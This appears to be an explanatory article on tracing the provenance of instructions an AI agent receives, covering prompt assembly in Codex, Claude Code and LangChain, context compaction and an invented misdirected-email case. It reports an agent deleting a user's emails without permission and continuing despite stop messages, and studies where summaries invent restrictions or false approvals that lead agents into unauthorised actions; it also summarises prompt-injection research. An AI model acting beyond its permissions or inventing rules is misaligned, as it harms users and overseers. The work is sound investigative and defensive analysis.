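# Provenance of instructions generated at run time in AI agent frameworks

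## What it means to know where an agent's instructions came from

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model writes out an action, such as a web search or an email. The software carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next action. Before each round, the software assembles the model's input from standing instructions, files, search results, saved notes and messages from other agents. The provenance of a text is who or what produced it, from which materials and by which steps. When an agent does something wrong, its operator (the person or organisation that configures and runs it) has to find out which texts led to the action and trace the provenance of each.

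Take an invented case. A company that supplies dental equipment runs an agent to look after its customer accounts. One Tuesday the agent emails the account file of a customer, Harlow Dental, to a bookkeeper who left Harlow two years ago. Five texts that the model had before it bear on where the file should go:

- the company's prompt, with an instruction to send customer files only to the contact in the customer register;
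- a project file in the agent's working folder, with a rule to look for a newer contact if the register entry is more than a year old;
- a note the agent saved in March, which gives the bookkeeper's address as Harlow's contact;
- a web page the agent had just opened, an old business directory with the same address;
- a task from another agent, which sorts incoming requests: send Harlow's file to their current contact today.

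The model reads tokens, units of text about the size of a word or part of one, and produces more tokens, but it cannot send email. The context window is the limit on how many tokens it can handle in one call. The harness is the software around the model that assembles the input, runs the tools and keeps the history. For each call, the harness sends a structured message, the request, to the model's provider, which turns it into the model input, the sequence of tokens that the model reads. A segment is a piece of a request with a single source, so the five texts above are five segments.

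A request to a model consists mostly of messages, each with a role. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, system messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the end user, assistant messages from the model and tool messages from programs. Other providers divide the roles differently, and the standing instructions at the top are commonly called the "system prompt". To act, the model writes a tool call, a message that names a program and supplies what it needs, such as an address and an attachment for an email. The harness, the software that calls the model, runs the program, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The trace is the record of all the requests, outputs, tool calls and results in a run.

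### Why roles do not separate instructions from data

A person would easily sort the five texts, recognizing the company's prompt as an order and the directory page as information. The model receives them all in one stream. *Inside the Prompt* (Yeung, 2026) gives the example of a system message telling the model that it is a helpful chatbot, a user's question about why the sky is blue, and an answer. Software splits each message into ordinary tokens, then joins the messages into a single string, with special tokens to mark where each one begins and ends and which role it has. These markers get their meaning from training on many conversations in this format. They are a convention, and *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) records different ones for different model families.

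A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) explains that a conventional model has one embedding per token, so the word "send" gets the same numbers whether it came from the company's prompt or the directory page. The model has to infer from the surrounding tokens whether the word is part of an order. The paper introduces a variant that marks the difference in the embedding itself. A token with embedding *e* keeps *e* if it belongs to an instruction and gets *Re* if it belongs to data, where *R* is a fixed rotation that turns each pair of coordinates by 90 degrees.

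They then placed stray instructions in either the instruction part or the data part of an input, and checked whether models obeyed those in the instruction part and ignored those in the data part. The variant scored 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than ordinary models with the same training, but the separation was still incomplete. The success rate of planted instructions fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark, but only from 45% to 36% on another. The method also requires someone to decide beforehand which texts are data, and it is not obvious how to classify a task that another agent wrote.

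Other technologies have solved this problem. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts that telephone engineers moved control signals to a channel separate from the voices in the 1980s, after which whistling into the handset had no effect on the switch. Databases have parameterised queries, which keep a visitor's input separate from the command so that the database never executes it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argued that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because they have no inherent distinction between data and instructions and only predict the next token. Prompt injection means putting text into material an agent reads so that the agent takes it as an instruction. The lack of an inherent distinction also matters when nobody is attacking, as in the Harlow case, where the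 old directory page was only out of date.

Roles can guide how much weight the model gives each text. OpenAI ranks its own fixed rules first, then system, developer and user messages. Tool results, quoted text and the model's earlier messages have no authority unless a higher instruction grants them some. Under that ranking, the directory page should have had no authority as an instruction, while the saved note's authority would depend on which kind of message the harness had put it in. OpenAI trains its models to follow the ranking, but it wrote in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models did not yet fully match the Model Spec, partly because training can never cover every situation.

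Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, measured what happens when instructions from sources much like those in the Harlow case conflict. Each of their 1,080 scenarios contains up to five incompatible instructions, drawn from the operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved note. In one scenario, each source specifies a different style for field names, so the reply shows which instruction the model followed. Qwen3-8B, a small model, followed the tool result.

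Across 14 models and nearly 1.9 million replies, the operator's line, sent first in the system message, won 6 to 17% of its conflicts with a later line on the Qwen 3 models and 12 to 42% on Qwen 3.5. On OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, whose training included the ranking, it won 63% and 76% when the model followed either line. Position mattered too. If two conflicting lines shared a message, the first won 72 to 95% of the time, but in separate messages its share was only 23 to 63%. And when the task was to call a tool or write a file, the operator's policy did worse in the system message than the same words did in a labelled user message, on every model. (Tool descriptions also sit in the system message, which may explain some of that.)

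These were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and most of the instructions were one line long, so the percentages may not hold for a commercial agent with a long prompt. Still, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) found in *IH-Benchmark* that state-of-the-art models also vary in how well they follow the ranking. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell report in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) that a text's style affects which role a model attributes to it more than the role marker does, which may be one cause of this variation.

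Laddha and colleagues also found, by a keyword search, that at most 3% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions flagged the conflict or hedged. This matters for investigations because an agent that does not follow the company's rule about the register will probably not say so.

### Presence, origin and influence

An investigator of the Harlow email needs to find out three things. *Presence* is whether a text was in the model input when the model wrote the tool call. *Origin* is who or what produced the text. *Influence* is whether the agent would have acted differently without the text.

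If the trace contains the full request, with all five segments in it, that is almost enough to establish which instructions were present. Some doubt remains because OpenAI reserves the right to insert system messages that the developer never sees. Without the request, the operator may have every version of the project file, with the author of each edit, and still not know whether the harness left the file out that Tuesday to save space.

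Finding the bookkeeper's address in a source does not show that the source influenced the agent. The address was in both the note and the directory page, so if the investigator deletes either one and runs the model again, the model may take the address from the other. Testing them one at a time could therefore make it seem that neither had any effect. A search of the trace for the address would also miss the project file, which contains no address, even though the file's rule may have led the agent to look for a newer contact.

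Suppose the reruns identify the note as the cause, and that without it the agent uses the register. The investigator then knows that the note influenced the agent, but knows little about where its contents came from. The harness logged that the agent saved the note in March, but agents make notes of what they read, so the address could have come from an employee or from a stranger posing as Harlow. The message's role doesn't help much, because in OpenAI's scheme the user role is also a catch-all for data, and developers may send "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. The task from the sorting agent could well have arrived as a user message, though no user typed it.

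Knowing where a text came from also does not show how the model treated it. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran 450 tasks on open-weight models, varying the authority of a statement's source while keeping the statement, its position, the task and the policy fixed. The trusted and untrusted versions produced different actions in 5.4% of the cases they class as competing and 1.7% of those they class as supporting. These low rates could mean that the models ignored the source, or that the statement had little effect whatever its source. A record of the statement's origin would be the same in either case.

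### Provenance as a graph

An AI agent's instructions may come from sources that have sources of their own. *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard for recording such chains, long predates today's AI agents. It was published by W3C, the consortium that sets standards for the web, and it defines three basic kinds of item. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a message. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a party that bears some responsibility, and it may be a person, an organisation or running software, so the term covers more than AI agents.

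Suppose the March note came from an email. The step that saved the note to memory is then an activity that used the email and generated the note. The AI agent is responsible for that step, and it acted on the company's behalf. On the Tuesday, a model call used the note and the other four segments and generated the tool call, which the harness used to send the file. If the investigator draws the texts and steps as points and these relations as arrows, they can trace the wrong address back to the March email and ask who wrote it.

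A derivation arrow requires both use and generation, but the source must also have influenced the result. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint and generated the picture, but the picture does not derive from that paint. The standard leaves open how to determine whether influence occurred. A harness can log that the model call used five segments, but any of the five may have had no influence on the output.

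A PROV record is someone's account of what happened, and two conflicting accounts can both be valid PROV, according to the documentation of prov, a software library for the standard. For this reason, W3C lets a set of provenance statements have its own provenance, with an author and a date. In the Harlow case, the supplier's own harness produced the record.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of tracing methods that adapts PROV to AI agents, also distinguishes the evidence that supports an outcome from whatever influenced it. A false memory can cause an action without supporting it. Harlow's note would be an example. It may have determined the address, but it gave no good reason to use that address, since the bookkeeper had left. Conversely, if the agent had looked up the correct contact in the register and then ignored it, the trace would contain sound evidence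 that had no influence on the outcome.

An investigator can judge support by comparing what a text contains with what the agent did. Testing influence usually requires rerunning the agent without the text, or a similar test, because influence is a claim about what would have happened otherwise. As Wang and colleagues point out, an investigator can establish from a log that another agent produced a message, but never that the outcome would have been different without it. The agent's own explanation is also weak evidence of influence, because the model may not have relied on the sources it names, and a saved note can influence it without appearing in the explanation.

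### Who asks, and for what

The supplier's engineers want the fault to stop, so they care most about which instruction influenced the agent. If the project file's rule caused the fault and they delete the note instead, they fix Harlow's account, but the fault could still happen to the next customer who has an old register entry.

A security team wants to know whether someone planted the address, which is a question of origin. It will also want to search other runs for the same directory page, which is worth doing before anyone knows whether the page had any effect. David C advises such teams to log enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and its tool use. He notes that an attacker usually has to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may expose an early attempt.

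An outside auditor is more likely to check whether the company followed its own procedures. The W3C standard includes an example from the consortium's own work, in which auditors could use a record to confirm that a publication request preceded each working draft. For the supplier, the equivalent would be a record of who approved the project file and whether the model received the approved version. The auditor would not have made this record, and Wang and colleagues point out that a trace is only as trustworthy as the party holding it unless it is protected against later changes.

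Harlow Dental has the least information. It did not configure the agent and has no trace, and it may know only that a former bookkeeper received its file. To hold anyone responsible, it needs to know who produced the text that misdirected the agent and whether the bookkeeper would have received the file without that text. The supplier, the company it would be complaining about, holds the records that could establish either.

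## How an agent's request to the model is assembled

Usually no file contains the full prompt that an agent received. The harness assembles the request at the moment of the call, from pieces that different people wrote at different times, and some pieces exist only as the output of a program. To establish which texts the agent had that Tuesday, an investigator of the Harlow email has to know how that particular harness works.

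Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software, is a good first example because anyone can read the source code of its harness, a program that runs on the user's computer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), by OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin, explains how the harness builds a request. Some details have probably changed since the article was published on 23 January. *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (Releasebot, 2026), which reproduces OpenAI's release notes, lists nine numbered versions between 27 October and 18 November, ending with 0.170.0.

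### The parts of a Codex request

For each model call, Codex sends a request to OpenAI's Responses API, the interface through which programs use the company's models. Most of the text for the model is in the request's `instructions`, `tools` and `input` fields.

The `instructions` field holds the base instructions, which are general rules for the agent. OpenAI writes these for particular models and ships them with Codex, so updating Codex or switching models can change them without the user editing anything. If the user names a replacement file in `config.toml`, the configuration file, Codex sends that file's contents instead.

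The `tools` field lists the programs that the model may call. An entry typically has the program's name, a description in ordinary prose and the arguments it takes. In Bolin's example, Codex supplies tools for running shell commands and keeping a plan, OpenAI supplies a web search, and an MCP server supplies a weather forecast. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The model relies on the weather tool's description to decide when to use it, and the author of that description may have no connection with OpenAI or the user.

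The `input` field is a list of messages. Codex inserts up to four of them before the user's own.

Codex's request to the model starts with a developer-role message about permissions. It covers which files and network addresses a command may reach, which folders the command may write to, and when the model should ask the user before running one. Codex builds the message from a template, filling the gaps with short texts that come with the program, such as `workspace_write.md`. The finished message is not in any file, but an investigator with the same version of Codex and the same settings should be able to reproduce it. The restrictions it describes apply only to Codex's own shell tool. Tools from MCP servers are not subject to them and have to enforce their own limits.

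If `config.toml` has a `developer_instructions` entry, Codex adds its text as another developer message.

Next come the project's instructions, in a single message with the user role. They usually come from several files named `AGENTS.md`, which Codex collects by a procedure that OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* sets out:

1. In its own home folder, Codex looks for `AGENTS.override.md`, then for `AGENTS.md`, and takes the first that is not empty.
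2. It then starts at the top folder of the project and walks down to the folder where the user launched it. In each folder it takes at most one file, again preferring the override. The user can configure other file names for it to try last.
3. It joins the files in that order, with blank lines between them, and stops adding files when the total reaches a limit, 32 KiB by default.

A developer might correct `AGENTS.md`, see the correction in the project's history and never learn that the model did not receive it because of an override file in the same folder. Codex also adds the most specific files last, so if the general files are long, the size limit cuts the specific ones first.

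OpenAI describes later files as overriding earlier ones, but Codex does not remove the earlier text, so the model receives both rules and has to resolve the conflict. The open-weight models that Laddha and colleagues tested usually followed the first of two conflicting lines in the same message, the opposite of what OpenAI's documentation suggests. OpenAI's Codex models may behave differently, but the order of the files does not guarantee which rule they will follow.

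The last inserted message describes the environment and also has the user role. In January it held the working folder and the name of the user's shell, the program that interprets commands. *Agent IDE* (2026), a separate project that started from a copy of Codex, preserves OpenAI's history of code changes, which shows how often these details change. In that history, Ahmed Ibrahim removed the permission settings from the environment message on 12 January because the permissions message already contained them. On 2 February, another developer added basic information about the state of the project's version control to the start of the session. In the record for 26 February, the environment message includes the current date and time zone.

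The project file in the Harlow case has a rule about register entries more than a year old, and a model can apply that rule only if it has the current date. An investigator who restarts the agent a month later, instead of reusing the recorded message, gives the model a different date and may get a different action.

Codex then adds the user's words. In a code editor, the Codex extension also sends material that the user did not type. OpenAI's *Codex Manual* describes this material in one place as the user's open files and in another as the list of open files and the selected text. Inspecting the actual request is the only reliable way to tell whether the model received the contents of the open files or a list of their names.

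The table lists the segments in the order the model reads them. It includes the system message, which OpenAI's server adds, and the items that accumulate once the agent starts work.

| Segment | Author | Role | When it is computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message | OpenAI | system | On the server, when it builds the model input |
| Tool definitions | OpenAI, and the owners of any MCP servers | None in the request | When Codex lists the tools; an MCP server can change its part during a run |
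| Base instructions | OpenAI, unless the user names another file | None in the request | Before release, as fixed text; Codex picks the version for the model |
| Permissions message | OpenAI wrote the pieces; the user's settings select them | developer | At the start, and again when the settings change |
| Developer instructions (optional) | Whoever edits the configuration file | developer | At the start |
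| Project files (optional) | The user and the project's contributors | user | At the start, once per run |
| Environment message | The harness | user | At the start, and again when the working folder changes |
| User's words | The user | user | When the user sends them |
| Reasoning and tool calls | The model | None; a type marks them | After each model call |
| Tool results | The tool, or whoever wrote the material it returns | None; a type marks them | After each tool call |

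The opening request in a Codex trace can contain three messages with the user role, but the user typed only one of them. An investigator who searched the trace by role for the user's request would also find rules from colleagues and a message that the program composed.

### From the request to the model input

OpenAI's server builds the model input by putting its own system message first, followed by the tools, the base instructions and the contents of `input`. Codex determines the content of the tools and the base instructions but not their position, and it has no control over the content of the system message. A log of everything Codex sends would therefore not be a full record of the model input.

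A client's log is better evidence that a text was in the model's input than that it was absent. A sentence in the logged request very probably reached the model, but a sentence missing from the request may have reached it too, because the server could have added it.

The server can supply other text besides the system message. In Bolin's example, the entry for OpenAI's web search has only a type and one setting, so any explanation of the tool that the model reads must come from OpenAI. A request may also leave out the main prompt. OpenAI's API reference lists a `prompt` field that takes the identifier of a stored template, its version and the values to insert into it. OpenAI's *Agent definitions* presents this as an alternative to embedding the whole system prompt in the code. Because the provider holds the template's wording, an auditor of such an agent would need the stored template as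 well as the log.

The API also has a `previous_response_id` field, which lets a program refer to an earlier response and have the server supply the conversation so far. The thirtieth request of a run might then contain one identifier and one new tool result. Codex does not use this field and instead sends the whole history every time, mainly to keep each request self-contained and to support customers who have asked OpenAI not to retain their data. Its requests are therefore more complete than those of a harness that relies on the server to store the conversation.

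Codex's logged requests still contain parts that the operator cannot read. When the model reasons before it acts, the server returns a short plain-text summary of the reasoning and an encrypted copy of the full text. Codex sends both back with the next request, and the server decrypts the reasoning for the model. The operator can see in the log that the model received earlier reasoning, and can read the summary, but not the full text.

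Users can also point Codex at a different server that accepts the same kind of request, and Bolin notes that such a server may arrange the prompt in its own way. The same logged request could therefore produce different model inputs on two servers. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals*, Codex can also use open models that run locally. An operator who runs a model locally controls the server too, and so can record the exact tokens the model receives.

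### What changes during a run

Each round of tool calls makes the next request longer. In Bolin's example, the user wants to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file, and the model calls the shell tool to print the file. The next request repeats the previous one and adds the model's reasoning, the tool call and its output, so the model input now includes text from whoever wrote the README.

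OpenAI's engineers try to leave the earlier part of the input unchanged so that the provider can reuse its computation from the previous call. This technique, known as prompt caching, works only for an opening stretch that matches token for token. With caching, the computation needed to run the model over a conversation grows in proportion to the conversation's length rather than to the square of its length.

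When something changes during a conversation, Codex appends a new message and leaves the old one in place. If the user changes the permissions, Codex adds a developer message in the same format as the earlier one. If the working folder changes, it adds a new environment message. After a user tightens the permissions partway through a run, the request therefore contains both the looser and the stricter version, and the model has to infer that the later one applies.

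Each request contains the previous messages in their original order, so an investigator can recover most of what the model read earlier in a run from the last request, unless compaction has replaced the history with a summary.

The list of tools has its own field and does not accumulate in this way. A full list shows only the tools offered at that moment, so the last request would not show that a tool had a different description at the twelfth call. An MCP server can change its list during a run and notify the harness. However, the tools come near the start of the model input, so accepting the change may force the provider to recompute everything after them, which gives the harness a reason to delay it. The server's records would show which descriptions it offered and when, but not when the model received them.

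The order of the tool list can also vary. Early support for MCP in Codex had a bug that listed the same tools in a different order from one request to the next, which caused cache misses. A character-by-character comparison of the requests would have shown a change even though no one had edited anything.

Newer methods add tools later in the sequence. With tool search, which OpenAI offers on gpt-5.4 and later models, the developer marks some tools as deferred. The model searches for a deferred tool when it needs one, and the tool's definition enters at the end of the context window, which keeps the cache intact. Whether a tool description is present then depends on what the model searched for. According to Releasebot, Codex has also sent tool updates incrementally by default to models on Google Cloud's Vertex AI service since version 0.167.2, dated 12 November 2026. With these updates, an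 investigator may have to combine several of them to determine which tools the model had.

Upgrades can also change the list. From version 0.169.0, released a day later, the non-interactive form of Codex disables a project's MCP servers in folders the user has not marked as trusted, even if the user has allowed the agent to write there. The same command in the same folder may therefore give the model fewer tools after an upgrade.

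Tool results can change on their way to the model. *Codex CLI v0.151.0* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that, before that version, an extension to Codex could only observe what the model did after an MCP server returned a result, but it can now rewrite the result before the model reads it. A company might use this to remove customers' personal details. Text in the model input can therefore come from both the server and the extension, and the server's log of the result may not match what the model read.

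### Files that Claude Code loads along the way

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also collects instructions from files, but it continues to load them while it works. Its source code is closed, as commenters quoted by InfoQ pointed out, so outsiders mostly have to rely on Anthropic's documentation. The company updates this documentation frequently, and the page on instruction files mentions releases as recent as 2.1.309.

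The main instruction files are named `CLAUDE.md`. At launch, Claude Code reads the organisation's centrally managed file, if there is one, then the user's personal file, then the project's files. It looks in every folder from the top of the file system down to the working folder, and after each `CLAUDE.md` it adds any `CLAUDE.local.md`, a file for private notes that people normally keep out of the shared project. It joins all of these files and sends them as a user message after the system prompt.

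Folders below the working folder may have instruction files too. Claude Code loads one of these only when the agent reads or changes another file in the same folder. Suppose the dental supplier ran its agent on Claude Code and kept the rule about old register entries in a `CLAUDE.md` inside the `customers` folder. The rule would be absent at the start of every run and would appear only when the agent opened a file in `customers`. If the agent had already chosen an address from the saved note by then, it would have made the choice without the rule. An investigator therefore needs to know whether the agent loaded the file before or after it chose the address.

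A team can also limit a rule to certain files by listing path patterns in the rule's header. Claude Code then loads the rule when the agent works with a matching file. If the header contains a syntax error, Claude Code ignores the header and applies the rule to all files.

An instruction file may import others with an `@` sign and a path, and those may import further files, up to four steps deep. Claude Code inserts their text with that of the file that imports them, so one segment may contain text by several authors. The first time a project imports a file from outside its working folder, the user has to approve it. If the user declines, those imports stay off and the approval prompt does not appear again, so the user's agent may lack instructions that colleagues' agents receive.

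The import sign also affects which role the text gets. With `@AGENTS.md` in a `CLAUDE.md`, the text of that file arrives with the other instructions in the user message. If the author instead asks the model in plain words to read `AGENTS.md`, the model may never open it, and if it does, the text arrives as a tool result. OpenAI trains its models on a ranking in which tool results have no authority by default. Anthropic trains its models separately, but the text's role still depends on which method the author uses.

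Claude Code has been able to read `AGENTS.md` without an import since version 2.1.277. By default, it does so only if it finds no `CLAUDE.md` or `CLAUDE.local.md` in the working folder or any folder above it. The user's personal file and the organisation's file don't count. So a developer who creates a `CLAUDE.local.md` for private notes stops the agent from reading the team's `AGENTS.md` on that machine. Agents running the same version of Claude Code on identical copies of a project can therefore start with different instructions.

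The model does not always receive the full text of an instruction file. Claude Code removes comments marked as notes for human maintainers and strips the headers from rule files. The model can still see the comments if the agent opens the file directly. Claude Code also skips a `CLAUDE.md` larger than 4 MiB. Files that load during the run have a lower limit, and the model gets only the beginning of a longer file, with a note that it can read the rest. This limit is 40,000 characters for a context window of 200,000 tokens. For a window of a million tokens, it is 200,000 characters on Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 but 150,000 on later models, so upgrading to a newer model could cut off the end of an unchanged instruction file.

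Anthropic warns that Claude may pick arbitrarily between two contradictory instructions, and advises users to keep their files consistent. It does not promise that later files override earlier ones. This is more cautious than OpenAI's account of overriding, although both programs join the files together.

Hooks also add text. A hook is a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a set point, such as when a session starts or when the user submits a message. According to Anthropic's guide to hooks, for certain events, including these two, Claude Code adds the command's plain-text output to the model's context. Anthropic suggests using a hook to print the last five entries from the project's version control after each compaction, to remind the agent of recent work. Anyone who contributes to the project can write those entries, so the hook can give the model text that the person who set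 it up did not write.

When several hooks respond to the same event, Claude Code runs them in parallel and passes on the text from all of them. A hook can also return its text in a structured form, but Claude Code silently ignores text placed at the wrong level of that structure. The configuration would then list the hook and a log would show that it ran, even though the model never received its text.

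Some hooks ask a second model for a judgment, such as whether the agent has finished its task. If the answer is no, the agent continues with the second model's reason as its next instruction. No person wrote that instruction, and no file contains it. For instructions that do come from files, Claude Code offers a hook that logs which files it loads and why.

### System prompts that a function writes

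A company that builds its own agent often uses a framework, a software library that provides the loop and lets the developer supply the rest. In OpenAI's framework, the Agents SDK, the system prompt can be fixed text or the output of a function. OpenAI advises developers to start with fixed text and switch to a function when the instructions depend on the current user, the customer or the circumstances of the run.

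LangChain, another widely used framework, offers the same choice. According to LangChain's *dynamicSystemPromptMiddleware*, the function gets the agent's current state and sets the system prompt right before each model call. In an example from LangChain's *Agents*, the function starts the prompt with a line about being a helpful assistant, then adds a request for detailed technical answers if the user is an expert or simple explanations if the user is a beginner.

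If the dental supplier had written its agent this way, the code might look roughly like this:

```
function system_prompt(state, customer):
    text = "You look after customer accounts."
    if customer.register_entry is more than a year old:
        text = text + "Look for a newer contact."
    if state.plan is not empty:
        text = text + "Current plan: " + state.plan
    return text

repeat until the model stops calling tools:
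    tools   = the tools this user may use now
    request = system_prompt(state, customer) + tools + history
    reply   = call_model(request)
    history = history + reply + results of its tool calls
```

The sentence about a newer contact is in the source code, but the model receives it only for some customers. An auditor can learn from the code which prompts are possible, but to find out which one the model received on that Tuesday, they also need the age of the register entry and the agent's plan at the time of the call. Both may have changed since.

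The function also replaces the system prompt on each call, and `history` contains neither the old prompt nor the new one. Codex, by contrast, leaves an old permissions message in the conversation when it adds a new one. If an employee updates Harlow's register entry between the third call and the fourth, the final request has no trace of the sentence about a newer contact, though that sentence may have been the reason for a search the agent made on its third call.

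A framework can change the rest of the request in the same way. One LangChain example hides every tool whose name does not begin with `public_` until the user logs in. Another gives read-only tools to anyone whose permissions the program cannot determine. A third switches from a smaller model to a larger one once the conversation has more than ten messages. If an agent behaves differently late in a conversation, its instructions or tools may have changed, or the framework may have sent the same text to a different model.

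OpenAI distinguishes the conversation history, which the model receives, from the run context, which only the program's code can access. In its example, the run context holds the name and number of a user, John. The model does not receive this record, but it calls a tool that looks up the user's age and returns a sentence containing John's name. This puts part of the run context into the conversation. The trace would show the tool as the source of the sentence, and an investigator would have to read the tool's code to discover that the name came from the run context.

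aerickson-clt posted code for an agent that makes plans in a question on LangChain's forum, *Migrating from langgraph.prebuilt.create_react_agent to langchain.agents.create_agent missing feature*. Before each call, a function adds some past context and the steps of the current plan to a base prompt and puts everything into the system message. Version 1 of LangChain had dropped the argument that accepted this function, and a reply pointed the developer to the newer mechanism for the same purpose. The agent has a tool for creating plans, so the model presumably wrote the steps in an earlier call. The function gives them the role that normally carries the developer's instructions, and nothing in the message marks them as the model's own.

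## Instructions that models write: summaries, memories and tasks for other agents

The plan in that developer's system prompt is a derived instruction, meaning one that a model wrote during a run, for itself or another agent. Model output becomes a later instruction in three main ways. In compaction, a model summarises a long history and the run continues from the summary. In memory, an agent saves notes that the harness loads in later runs. In delegation, an agent writes a task for another agent. Each time, a model turns text from several sources into one new text. A log can show which model call produced the new text, but not which source each sentence came from.

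### How compaction works

Before a long run fills the context window, the harness has a model summarise the conversation, and the summary replaces most of the history. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reprints a prompt that Codex uses for this. The prompt instructs the model to write a "handoff summary for another LLM that will resume the task", with the progress so far, key decisions, constraints, user preferences and next steps. It does not instruct the model to give the source of each item.

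If the Harlow agent had compacted its history that Tuesday, just after opening the old business directory, the summary call would have included the company's rule, the saved note, the sorting agent's task and the directory page. The summary might have included the line "Harlow's contact is the former bookkeeper's address; next, send the file". A stranger's directory entry would then have become a next step in the agent's own notes, with no record of which directory it came from or how old that directory was.

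Compaction also changes the role of the text it summarizes. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and in Codex when it compacts locally, and each time the harness inserted the summary as a user message. The code of eight other harnesses, including Gemini CLI and LangChain, does the same. Before compaction, the roles separate the user's words from tool results, but afterwards the summary's versions of both have the user role. Codex adds a short introduction that attributes the summary to "another language model", so anyone reading the request can tell that a model wrote the summary, but not who wrote the material it summarizes.

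### Instructions that disappear

In February 2026, an agent deleted emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, Director of Alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Yue was using OpenClaw, open-source software that connects messaging apps to an AI agent. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the same workflow had run well on a test inbox for weeks. In her account, reprinted in Willison (2026), Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which, she wrote, "it lost my original instruction".

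Her explanation is plausible, but she would need the summary to confirm it. The summary would show whether the instruction had been left out or the model had it and disregarded it. A screenshot shows Yue telling the agent to stop three times, at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m., while it continued to run commands. It does not show whether the harness had passed those messages to the model by then.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives a very similar example. A user sets a condition on how the agent should handle some emails, but the summary omits it and describes the task as deleting promotional messages and spam. When the user tells the agent to continue, it deletes ten emails without approval. The paper calls such conditions side constraints because they govern how the agent does a task rather than what the task is.

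Summaries seem to lose instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, most easily. In real coding sessions, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that compaction dropped these instructions six times more often than descriptions of what to build. In a test with three rules, about one was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. Yet forcing compaction earlier barely changed the task scores of models with a context window of a million tokens. An operator who only checks whether agents finish their work could therefore miss the loss.

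In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found that compaction raised the rate at which agents broke a rule from 0% to 30% across seven models and 1,323 episodes. The rate stayed at 0% when the summary included the rule and rose to 38% when it did not. The effect was 8.3 times larger for an organisation's own policies, such as the supplier's rule about the customer register, than for hard safety norms. Agents without the rule still complied in 62% of episodes, so an action that follows a rule is poor evidence that the model still had the rule. Chen brought violations back to 0% by pinning the rules, which took about 47 tokens, although this still failed in some situations.

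Claude Code restores some instructions itself. Anthropic lists what happens to each kind of text:

| Text before compaction | What the model has afterwards |
|---|---|
| `CLAUDE.md` in the project's top folder | A fresh copy from disk |
| `CLAUDE.md` in a lower folder, or a rule limited to certain files | Whatever the summary keeps, until the agent works with a matching file again |
| An instruction typed into the conversation | Whatever the summary keeps |
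| Skills (instructions that the agent loads for particular tasks) | The start of each long one; the oldest may drop out |
| Files the agent has read or edited | Up to five, chosen by how recently they changed; only the path of any file over 5,000 tokens |

If the supplier kept its rule about old register entries in the `customers` folder, the agent could read the rule in the morning, compact its history at noon and then choose Harlow's address without the rule. Claude Code rereads the top-level file from disk at compaction, so a colleague's edit during the run can take effect then. An investigator who finds the file in the first request therefore can't assume that the agent worked from that version all day. Anthropic suggests running a hook after each compaction because compaction "can lose important details".

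### Rules that nobody gave

A summary may also contain permissions or restrictions with no basis in the history. Chu (2026, *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*) gave small open-weight models record-keeping, reporting and coding tasks, each with a ledger of what the agent was allowed to do. After compaction, the model received only the system prompt and its own summary. Chu then looked for sentences about permission that contradicted the ledger.

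Among 2,138 summaries from one set of tasks, 1.2% of those by Qwen3-8B and 2.4% of those by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b contained an invented or overstated restriction. False approvals appeared in 0.1% and 1.3%, respectively. The true rates may be higher, because the two AI readers that confirmed the errors checked only summaries that a simpler program had flagged.

In one case, Ben Mehta, a character in the task, approved a rename and withdrew his approval two steps later. The summary recorded the approval, with a condition, but left out the withdrawal. Chu ran the model four times from that summary, and it went ahead with the rename twice. When neutral filler replaced the sentence about the approval, the model didn't go ahead with the rename in any run.

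Across 30 summaries with false approvals, the same edit reduced the number of runs with unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 of 120. Agents that kept the full history took no unauthorised actions. Chu combined two sets of runs for this comparison after seeing the results, and a later set had a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 of 48. Unsupported restrictions were more common, but their influence was harder to establish. In the main planned test, agents asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the restriction and 119 without it, a difference that was not significant.

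Chu also traced where 64 of the unsupported restrictions came from. In 46 cases, the agent's earlier reasoning had already linked the action to approval, often as a guess such as "Before publishing, I might need approval". Most of the 64 came from tasks that mentioned approval only in a tool description and in the system prompt line "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced that line with one that limited approval to actions for which the rules or the user's request required it. The share of summaries with unsupported restrictions fell from 5.0% to 1.8%, and on a separate set of tasks it fell from 1.8% to 0.3%.

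The new line is itself a rule, so this doesn't prove that the old line caused the errors. But it suggests a likely sequence in which the operator writes a vague sentence, the model makes a guess based on it, and the guess becomes a requirement in the summary. An investigator who had only the summary would find a firm rule and could trace it only to the model.

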